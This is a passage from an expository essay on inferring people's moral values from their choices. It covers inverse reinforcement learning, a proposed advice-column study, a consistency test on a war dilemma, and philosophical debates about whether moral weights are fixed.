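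Reversed values can also cause problems in practice. Some models let a judge have negative reliability, so the researcher can learn from people who consistently give the wrong answer. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) notes that reversing both the rewards and the reliabilities in such a model leaves its predictions unchanged. The researcher therefore has to decide which judges to trust.

For advice columns, a more realistic worry is that a fitted weight may combine a value with a bias. Judges with a dishonesty weight of 1.5 may believe that lies deserve that weight, or they may believe that lies deserve only 1.0 but add another 0.5 because stories about liars make them angry. Their verdicts would be the same in every case. The difference matters to anyone who wants a machine to act on people's values without copying their mistakes, though not to someone who only wants to predict verdicts.

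In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about people who learn from experience. If an option succeeds 40% of the time but a person perceives half its failures as successes, that person behaves exactly like an unbiased person for whom it succeeds 70% of the time. An observer who sees only their choices can't tell them apart. Confirmation bias makes people discount evidence against what they already believe, and the observer can detect it by forcing a run of failures. An unbiased person gives up on the option, while a biased person who was already confident in it tends to keep choosing it. The test can fail if the bias doesn't depend on the person's beliefs.

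### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's values and mistakes, and often agree. They infer that people share assumptions about rationality that don't come from observation alone, and suggest building a minimal set of these assumptions into the method.

A bias can even help researchers infer what a person values, if they know about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An overoptimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so a researcher who knows about the optimism can tell which reward the person prefers.

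Learning the biases from behaviour is harder. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) reports that learning them can work better than assuming the wrong bias. But it required replacing an exact model of planning with an approximate one, which lost more accuracy than learning the biases gained. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) says that much work on human error assumes people's behaviour follows a fixed rule, but the kidney-allocation studies suggest that some people's weights drift over a few weeks.

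Connections between values can also rule out some explanations. In de Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. Anyone who knows that and knows what she believes about vaccines can predict that she will value the vaccination. Similarly, if a columnist objects to lies because they destroy trust, the dishonesty weight should be smaller when no relationship is at stake, and further letters could test this. But the prediction assumes that the columnist's values fit together rationally, which is an assumption about the planner.

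A researcher could also trust some kinds of behaviour more than others. One proposal in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* is to rely on what people say about how they want their lives to go, but the reply is that people may be mistaken about that too. For letters, a researcher might trust people's verdicts after a week of reflection more than their first reactions, but would have to defend that choice.

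Combining different kinds of data is useful even without new assumptions about human error. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone if each determines something that the other doesn't. Most sources from a single environment have similar ambiguities, so Skalse and colleagues suggest using several environments. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch analyse what behaviour in one environment can determine when people choose with a known kind of noise. Later work has shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough.

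In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a way to choose the environments. Their program first observes an expert in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the one likely to reveal most about the rewards that are still uncertain. In their tests, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. For an advice column, a new environment could be the same letter with different consequences, such as the sister planning to publish her novel instead of keeping it in a drawer. But new environments can't separate values from mistakes if the planner is unknown.

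### A study that could detect changed weights

Researchers could test whether the weights change with context by editing letters instead of collecting them. They could write four versions of a letter, in which the writer tells a harmless lie, tells a harmful lie, tells a hurtful truth, or neither lies nor does harm. Each version would involve a sister in one copy and a colleague in another, with everything else the same. Dishonesty and harm would then vary independently, and the selection of cases wouldn't depend on which writers felt enough doubt to ask for advice.

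The table shows the share of judges who would blame the writer in each version if they judged the sister letters with the usual weights. The other rows show possible results for the colleague letters.

| | Neither | Lie | Harm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | 27% | 62% | 50% | 82% |
| Colleague, twice the noise | 38% | 56% | 50% | 68% |
| Colleague, baseline of 0 instead of −1 | 50% | 82% | 73% | 92% |
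| Colleague, harm weight of 2.0 | 27% | 62% | 73% | 92% |
| Colleague, harm twice as great | 27% | 62% | 73% | 92% |

The verdicts alone can't show whether the harm weight is larger or the harm itself is greater, though they can distinguish a larger weight from extra noise and from a general readiness to blame. So the study also needs anchored scores from people who give no verdicts. They would compare the harm in each letter with fixed reference cases, such as losing a day's pay. If they thought the sister and the colleague suffered equally, the difference in verdicts would be evidence that the weight had changed.

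The same people should judge both contexts, so that differences between judges aren't mistaken for differences between contexts. Side-by-side ratings may inflate effects, so the sister and colleague versions should appear weeks apart, among unrelated letters, and a separate group should see only one of them. Judges should also rate wrongness from 0 to 100 and answer some letters twice to help measure noise. They shouldn't see anyone else's verdict.

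With 200 independent verdicts on each of the eight versions, the estimated change in the harm weight would have a standard error of about 0.25. The study could then detect an increase from 1.0 to 2.0, but not one from 1.0 to 1.25. It would also need many letters, because a result based on one could depend on details peculiar to the story about the novel.

Finally, the researchers should test their models on contexts left out of the fitting. They could fit the models to letters about siblings, colleagues and friends, then predict verdicts about neighbours. One model would keep the weights fixed across contexts but let the baseline and noise vary, using a method like the one in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (2009). The other would also let the weights depend on something measured beforehand, such as how much care people expect in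 each relationship. The researchers could use a few of the neighbour letters to estimate the baseline and noise for both models, then predict the verdicts on the rest. If the model with varying weights predicted better, neither noise nor an accidental grouping of the letters would easily explain the improvement.

To find out whether a change reflects a value or a bias, the researchers could show judges their answers about the sister and the colleague and ask whether the relationship should have mattered. If a judge defends the difference, that is some reason to call it a value, assuming people's considered answers are more reliable than their first ones.

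## Whether there is a fixed metric over values to find

The best evidence that people can trade values off consistently comes from a dilemma about an invented war. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked 1,745 American adults how a country should end a war it is certain to win. The country can keep fighting the enemy's army, which spares civilians but kills soldiers on both sides, or it can bomb the enemy's cities, which kills civilians but ends the war sooner.

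Each participant judged 21 versions of the war and later judged them again with one detail of the story changed. Between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. In 15 versions, participants could compromise by sacrificing some of the civilians to save some of the soldiers, and 71% of participants did so at least once.

### A test of consistency

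The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) is an economics test of whether a single ranking could explain a series of choices. The table shows the options, in millions of lives, for two of the 21 versions.

| | Civilians spared and soldiers saved |
|---|---|
| First war | 3 and 0, 2 and 2, 1 and 4, 0 and 7 |
| Second war | 4 and 0, 3 and 1, 2 and 2, 1 and 3, 0 and 5 |

Suppose someone picks "2 and 2" in the first war. They turned down "1 and 4", so they must think "2 and 2" is at least as right. "1 and 4" is better than "1 and 3", because it saves a million more soldiers and just as many civilians, so they must also rank "2 and 2" above "1 and 3". If they then pick "1 and 3" in the second war, where "2 and 2" was also available, they have contradicted themselves. No fixed weights on the two kinds of life could produce both choices, and neither could any other ranking in which saving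 more lives is always better. Some contradictions involve several versions, and a participant could commit up to 152 of them.

In the main story, in which the civilians opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts, 71% of participants never contradicted themselves, and 94% had seven or fewer contradictions. In the two variants, 77% and 78% had none. Simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61 contradictions, and almost all had at least one. Guzmán and colleagues also simulated people who took each answer from a different, randomly chosen participant, so that they responded to the terms of the war as real people did on average. These simulated people had a median of 45 contradictions.

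Some participants passed easily, such as those who always spared every civilian and so couldn't contradict themselves. But among those who compromised at least once in the main story, 59% still had no contradictions, compared with 39% of simulated people who were consistent apart from one random slip.

### The weights behind the choices

Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers:

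v = α^(1/σ) c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) s^((σ−1)/σ)

Here v is how right an option seems, c and s are the numbers of civilians and soldiers who survive, α is the weight on civilians, and σ is how strongly people respond when the terms change. The estimates of σ were all close to 2. At exactly 2, the formula becomes:

v = √α √c + √(1−α) √s

This is a weighted sum like the one in the basic model, but the scores are square roots of the numbers of lives. In the main story α was 0.61, so the weights are 0.78 for civilians and 0.62 for soldiers. With these weights, the best options in the table are "1 and 4" in the first war and "2 and 2" in the second.

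The square roots make compromise possible. Guzmán and colleagues show in their supplement that a weighted sum of the plain numbers of survivors leads to all-or-nothing choices. If each civilian death saves more soldiers than one civilian is worth, the sum is highest when all the civilians are killed, and if it saves fewer, the sum is highest when none are. With square roots, each additional survivor of one kind adds less than the one before, so one civilian is worth 1.25 soldiers when equal numbers of each survive but 2.5 when four times as many soldiers survive. Even the best evidence for stable trade-offs therefore points to a fixed rule whose exchange rate changes with the numbers of survivors.

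The weights also changed with the story. When the civilians had supported the war, α fell to 0.49, so with equal numbers of survivors one civilian was worth about 1.0 soldiers. When the soldiers had volunteered, α rose to 0.80, and one civilian was worth about 2.1 soldiers, again with equal numbers. Most participants (78%) gave different answers to the two stories they read, and about half of these did not contradict themselves within either story. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people construct a ranking for each situation and discard it afterwards. The size of the shift is less certain, because participants read the stories one after the other, with a message pointing out the difference, and some may have guessed that it was supposed to matter.

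### Greene's objection

Guzmán and colleagues say their results refute Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which holds that people react emotionally against harming innocent people but use slower reasoning to add up the lives at stake. Greene and Fiery Cushman had suggested that the emotional reaction works like an alarm and can't be weighed against other considerations. If so, people would choose one extreme or the other and never compromise.

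Greene replied in a letter to the journal that the theory "does not deny that people can make compromise judgments". Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Greene*, answer that this misses their main point, which is that the theory must also explain why the compromises were consistent with each other. Greene had cited a version in which the brain integrates the emotional response with the count of lives. They object that this version has no step that picks the best option, so it gives no reason to expect consistency.

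The reply works against a theory that treats the alarm as non-negotiable. It is weaker against a theory that combines both responses into one total, because anyone who always picks the option with the highest total will pass the test. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene (2023) accepts that the dual-process theory "needs revision" but still holds that sacrificial dilemmas engage distinct emotional and rational processes.

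Guzmán and colleagues also argue that no inflexible rule or conscious reasoning could produce consistent compromises, since a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. But a person can compromise consistently by always taking the middle option and, if two options share the middle, taking the one that saves more soldiers. Someone who follows this rule in all 21 versions never contradicts themselves, so they can pass the test without weighing lives or remembering earlier answers. Most participants can't have used the rule, because it requires compromising at every opportunity, and those who compromised did so only 58% of the time. They also saved a larger share of the soldiers when bombing was more effective, which the rule doesn't take into account.

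### From one dilemma to others

The study shows that many people rank outcomes consistently for about fifteen minutes, in one dilemma where the researchers had already counted the outcomes. It doesn't show that someone who values a civilian at 1.25 soldiers has a stable exchange rate between honesty and kindness, or would value civilians the same way in a medical dilemma. GARP tests only whether a consistent ranking exists, and the exchange rates come from the formula that Guzmán and colleagues chose to fit.

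A similar test could use the letter about the sister's novel. Participants would choose whether to tell her everything, soften the criticism or praise the book, while the researchers varied how much each degree of frankness would hurt her. Contradictions in a person's answers would show that no single ranking of honesty and hurt explained them. But the researchers would first have to put numbers on frankness and hurt, whereas lives can simply be counted.

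### Measuring moral distance

A ranking shows which of two options is better, but a metric in the strict sense also measures how far apart two cases are. The philosopher Martin Peterson tries to measure these distances by asking people how similar cases are. He sets out the method in his 2017 book *The Ethics of Technology*, and Shrader-Frechette's review of the book describes the method in detail and criticises it.

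People rate the moral similarity of each pair of cases from 0 (fully similar) to 7 (not similar at all). A technique called multidimensional scaling then places the cases on a map, so that the distances between them match the ratings as closely as possible. Suppose someone rates three cases as follows:

| Pair | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cruel lie and cruel truth | 3 |
| Cruel lie and kind lie | 4 |
| Cruel truth and kind lie | 5 |

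The three cases form a right-angled triangle, with the cruel lie at the right angle. The cruel lie and the cruel truth differ only in deceit, so a researcher could label the side between them "dishonesty". The cruel lie and the kind lie differ only in hurt, so the other short side could be "harm". One unit of dishonesty then moves a case 3 steps across the map, and one unit of harm moves it 4. The researcher has learned this without asking anyone for a verdict. But the labels are the researcher's interpretation. The ratings don't determine which directions count as dimensions, because rotating the map leaves every distance the same.

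Peterson applies the method to the ethics of technology, using five principles: cost-benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness. Each principle has a paradigm case at the centre of the cases it clearly governs. A new case falls under the principle whose paradigm is closest. To test this, Peterson asked several hundred philosophers and students to rate how similar the cases were and choose the principle that best fitted each one. Most chose sustainability for a case about greenhouse gases, and precaution for Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power.

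Shrader-Frechette objects that "similar" means nothing until someone specifies in what respect. One person may compare two technologies by how fairly they distribute risks, and another by how bad an accident would be. Averaging their ratings would mix answers to two different questions. Peterson defends leaving the respect unspecified because he doubts that people can make accurate comparisons along dimensions chosen in advance. Shrader-Frechette replies that if they can't do that, there is little reason to trust their ratings of overall similarity. Fitting a separate map for each person would avoid the averaging, but a person's map would still be distorted if they compared different pairs in different respects.

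The case descriptions may also have determined some of the results. They were only 100 to 200 words long, and Shrader-Frechette points out that the one about greenhouse gases didn't mention fairness, costs or autonomy. Most people chose sustainability in that case, which is unsurprising given what the description left out.

Even an accurate map would leave out the trade-offs. When principles conflict, Peterson holds that every option is somewhat wrong, and allows the agent to choose among them at random as long as each principle has its due influence on the choice. The distances on the map don't show how much unfairness a given gain in safety would justify.

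### Kagan on adding up factors

Some philosophers doubt that there are fixed weights to find, however good the data. One reason concerns a common way of testing whether a factor matters, which is to compare two cases that differ only in that factor. *The Significance of Value Additivity* notes that Shelly Kagan calls arguments of this kind "contrast arguments". In an example by James Rachels, one man drowns his young cousin to get an inheritance. Another man plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already drowning and watches. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

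Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects that such arguments assume that a factor makes the same difference in every pair of cases. That is true only if the factors add up. Suppose the total also contains a term for their combination:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₁₂x₁x₂

One more unit of x₁ now raises z by w₁ + w₁₂x₂, which depends on x₂. Let x₁ be dishonesty, and let x₂ be 1 if the other person has agreed to a game that involves deception and 0 if not. If w₁ is 1.5 and w₁₂ is −1.5, a lie normally adds 1.5 to z but adds nothing in poker. Someone who compared only honest and bluffing poker players would wrongly conclude that dishonesty never matters.

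Combinations like this affect people's choices. Agrawal and colleagues had to add some to their weighted model before it matched a neural network on the Moral Machine data.

Kagan's objection is compatible with a fixed rule. The same three weights could apply in every context, even though the formula with the extra term isn't a simple sum of separate factors. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) says an adequate theory of the foundations of ethics would explain which factors outweigh others when they conflict, and he calls the result a "tradeoff schedule".

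### Dancy on reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy claims, more radically, that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one situation and against it, or not at all, in another. He calls this holism about reasons. In terms of weights, w(c) can fall to zero or change sign. *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) gives two of the standard examples. Borrowing a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but perhaps not if the lender stole it. The pleasure an act would bring is normally a reason to do it, but the pleasure someone gets from torturing a cat seems to make the torture worse.

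Dancy also argues that reasons don't always combine by addition. Particularist philosophers, including Dancy and Margaret Little, conclude that no finite set of principles could capture morality. If they are right, adding more dimensions and combinations will never produce a complete rule.

One reply is that the examples misdescribe the reasons. The reason for returning the book may be that the borrower got it from its rightful owner, and this reason is absent when the lender is a thief. Another reply is that a principle can include its own exceptions, so reasons that vary with the situation may still follow a fixed rule. *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007) calls the argument from holism to particularism "unsound or question-begging".

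W. D. Ross, who held an intermediate position, listed seven kinds of duty, such as keeping promises and improving oneself, and thought each always counts in the same direction. On this view, breaking a promise always counts against an act, even when something else outweighs it. Over and Greenberg made a similar assumption when they ruled out negative weights. But Ross also thought that each duty's strength depends on the circumstances and that no general rule determines it, so the theory supports fixed signs but not fixed weights. Dancy has since conceded that some reasons, a "privileged few", may have a fixed direction, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain.

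Berker argues that the full particularist view undermines itself. We can say that the Earth exerts a particular force on the Moon because the force follows a known law and combines with other forces in a known way to determine how the Moon moves. If forces followed no law and combined in no regular way, it would be unclear what "force" meant. The same goes for reasons that follow no rule and combine by no rule. Likewise, we can interpret a dishonesty weight of 1.5 in a particular case only if we know how it combines with the other weights.

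### Values without an exchange rate

Some philosophers deny that certain values have an exchange rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) reports that David Wiggins calls values incommensurable when no general rule sets how much of one makes up for a loss of the other in every situation where they arise. Incommensurability in this sense rules out fixed weights. But it is compatible with what Henry Richardson calls weak commensurability, the view that every conflict has a correct answer, though the standard for comparing the values may differ from one conflict to the next. A stronger view is that some conflicts have no correct ranking.

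The main argument for the stronger view uses small improvements. Joseph Raz imagines someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better, but it doesn't seem to. Similarly, suppose a columnist answering the letter about the novel can't say whether the kind lie or the cruel truth is worse. A weighted sum must then give them equal totals, say 1.0 each. If we make the lie slightly less dishonest, its total falls to 0.9, and the truth becomes worse. If the columnist still can't say which is worse, the model doesn't fit their judgements.

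Ordinary verdicts would hardly reveal this. A columnist who must choose and follows the logistic rule will call the truth worse 52% of the time after the change, instead of 50%, and a researcher would need thousands of answers to detect the difference. Guzmán and colleagues' participants also had to choose, so their consistency doesn't show that they thought every pair of options had a correct ranking. To test for this, a study would have to offer "neither is worse" as an answer and measure how large an improvement people need before they stop giving it.

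Even that answer would have several explanations, and the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* lists three. One option may be better, but we don't know which. "Better" may be vague and have borderline cases, as "bald" does. Or the options may be "on a par", which Ruth Chang proposes as a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, which we can compare without ranking either above the other or calling them equal.

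A model could allow for borderline cases by using a range of weights. Suppose harm has a weight of 1.0, dishonesty has any weight from 0.8 to 1.4, and one act counts as worse than another only if its total is higher at every weight in the range. Then neither the kind lie nor the cruel truth counts as worse. Reducing the lie's dishonesty score from 1 to 0.9 gives it a total between 0.72 and 1.26, so still neither is worse. The range could be the same in every context, which would make the rule fixed but less precise.

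### Rewriting changing weights as fixed ones

Anyone can turn changing weights into fixed ones by adding dimensions, which complicates the dispute over whether weights are fixed. Suppose judges give a lie a weight of 2.5 if the person deceived is the liar's child and 1.5 if it is anyone else. These numbers are invented, but the experiments on relationships make such a difference plausible. We can describe it as a single weight on dishonesty that changes with the relationship, or as two dimensions, "lying to one's child" and "lying to someone else", each with a fixed weight.

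| | Lie to one's child | Lie to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, changing weight | 2.5 × 1 = 2.5 | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 |
| Two dimensions, fixed weights | 2.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 0 = 2.5 | 2.5 × 0 + 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 |

This works for any number of dimensions and contexts. Start with weights that depend on the context c:

z = b + w₁(c)x₁ + w₂(c)x₂ + …

Number the contexts from 1 to K. For each dimension i and context k, define a new score xᵢₖ, which equals xᵢ when the case belongs to context k and 0 otherwise. Give it the weight wᵢₖ = wᵢ(k), which is just a number. Then in every case:

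wᵢ(c)xᵢ = wᵢ₁xᵢ₁ + wᵢ₂xᵢ₂ + … + wᵢₖxᵢₖ + … + wᵢ_K xᵢ_K

Only the term for the case's own context is nonzero, so the two sides are equal. The weights on the right are the same for every case, and the totals and predicted verdicts haven't changed. A baseline that depends on the context can be rewritten the same way.

In the extreme, each case can have its own dimension. If 62% of judges blame a letter writer, a dimension called "being this letter", with a weight of 0.49 and a baseline of zero, reproduces the 62%. Since fixed weights on a long enough list of dimensions can match any set of verdicts, we learn nothing about how people judge from the claim that such weights exist.

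Philosophers have met the same problem. Berker notes that particularists may have to exclude features such as "telling a lie in exactly this situation", because such a feature would always count the same way and so be a trivial counterexample to holism. Berker also points out that a single function can cover reasons that combine differently in different contexts, just as "add two numbers if both are even, otherwise multiply them" is one function.

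The consistency test also depends on how we describe the options. The person who chose "2 and 2" in one war and "1 and 3" in the other contradicted themselves only if sparing 2 million civilians is the same outcome in both. If sparing 2 million out of 3 million differs morally from sparing 2 million out of 4 million, there is no contradiction. Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty. Someone who considers every option equally right could make any series of choices without contradiction, so the researchers had to assume that people prefer to save more lives.

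### What a fixed metric would rule out

The claim that the weights are fixed has content only if someone first states a short list of dimensions and how to score them. Suppose the list has m dimensions and researchers fit the weights separately in K contexts. Because verdicts may be noisier in some contexts than in others, only the exchange rates are comparable. For any two dimensions i and j and any two contexts c and d, the claim then requires:

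wᵢ(c) / wⱼ(c) = wᵢ(d) / wⱼ(d)

This gives (m − 1)(K − 1) independent equations if none of the weights is zero. With two dimensions and two contexts, there is only one. With Over and Greenberg's 15 dimensions and the ten relationships that Earp and colleagues studied, there are 14 × 9 = 126, and verdicts could contradict any of them. If researchers may split a dimension whenever an equation fails, they can remove every equation, and the claim then rules out no pattern of verdicts.

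Splitting dimensions also quickly reduces the data available for each weight. Splitting fifteen dimensions by Yudkin and colleagues' 41 relationships gives 615, and splitting those by Nguyen and colleagues' 47 topics gives 28,905. Even Yudkin and colleagues' 369,161 posts would then provide only about 13 posts per weight.

A list can be short and still allow for context. The rule suggested by Earp and colleagues' results makes the weight on neglect depend on how much care people expect in a relationship, w(r) = α + βn(r). Multiplying by the neglect score x gives:

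w(r)x = αx + βn(r)x

A model can give neglect a fixed weight α and give a second dimension, "neglect multiplied by expected care", a fixed weight β. The overall weight on neglect then changes with the relationship, but the rule is the same everywhere. Once researchers have estimated α and β and surveyed the care people expect, the rule predicts the weight for relationships whose verdicts they haven't seen. It can therefore be proved wrong in a way that a dimension such as "lying to one's child" cannot. So evidence that relationships change judgements counts against one short list of dimensions without showing that every short list will fail.

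The two descriptions of lying give the same verdicts but imply different distances between lies. If dishonesty is one dimension whose weight changes, a lie to one's child contributes 2.5 and an equal lie to someone else contributes 1.5 on the same scale, so they are 1.0 apart. If the two lies fall on separate dimensions, the straight-line distance between them is √(2.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.9. Similarity ratings could therefore help distinguish the two descriptions, which verdicts can't do. People who see lying to a child as a graver form of the same wrong should rate the two lies as more similar than people who see it as a different wrong do. To avoid Shrader-Frechette's objection, researchers would have to ask about similarity in a specified respect, such as what makes each act wrong.

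No collection of letters can prove the particularist claim that a complete list of dimensions is impossible, because any finite collection fits some finite list. But as researchers add new contexts, the number of dimensions needed to predict verdicts in unfamiliar ones should level off if there is a fixed metric on a manageable list, and keep growing if the particularists are right.
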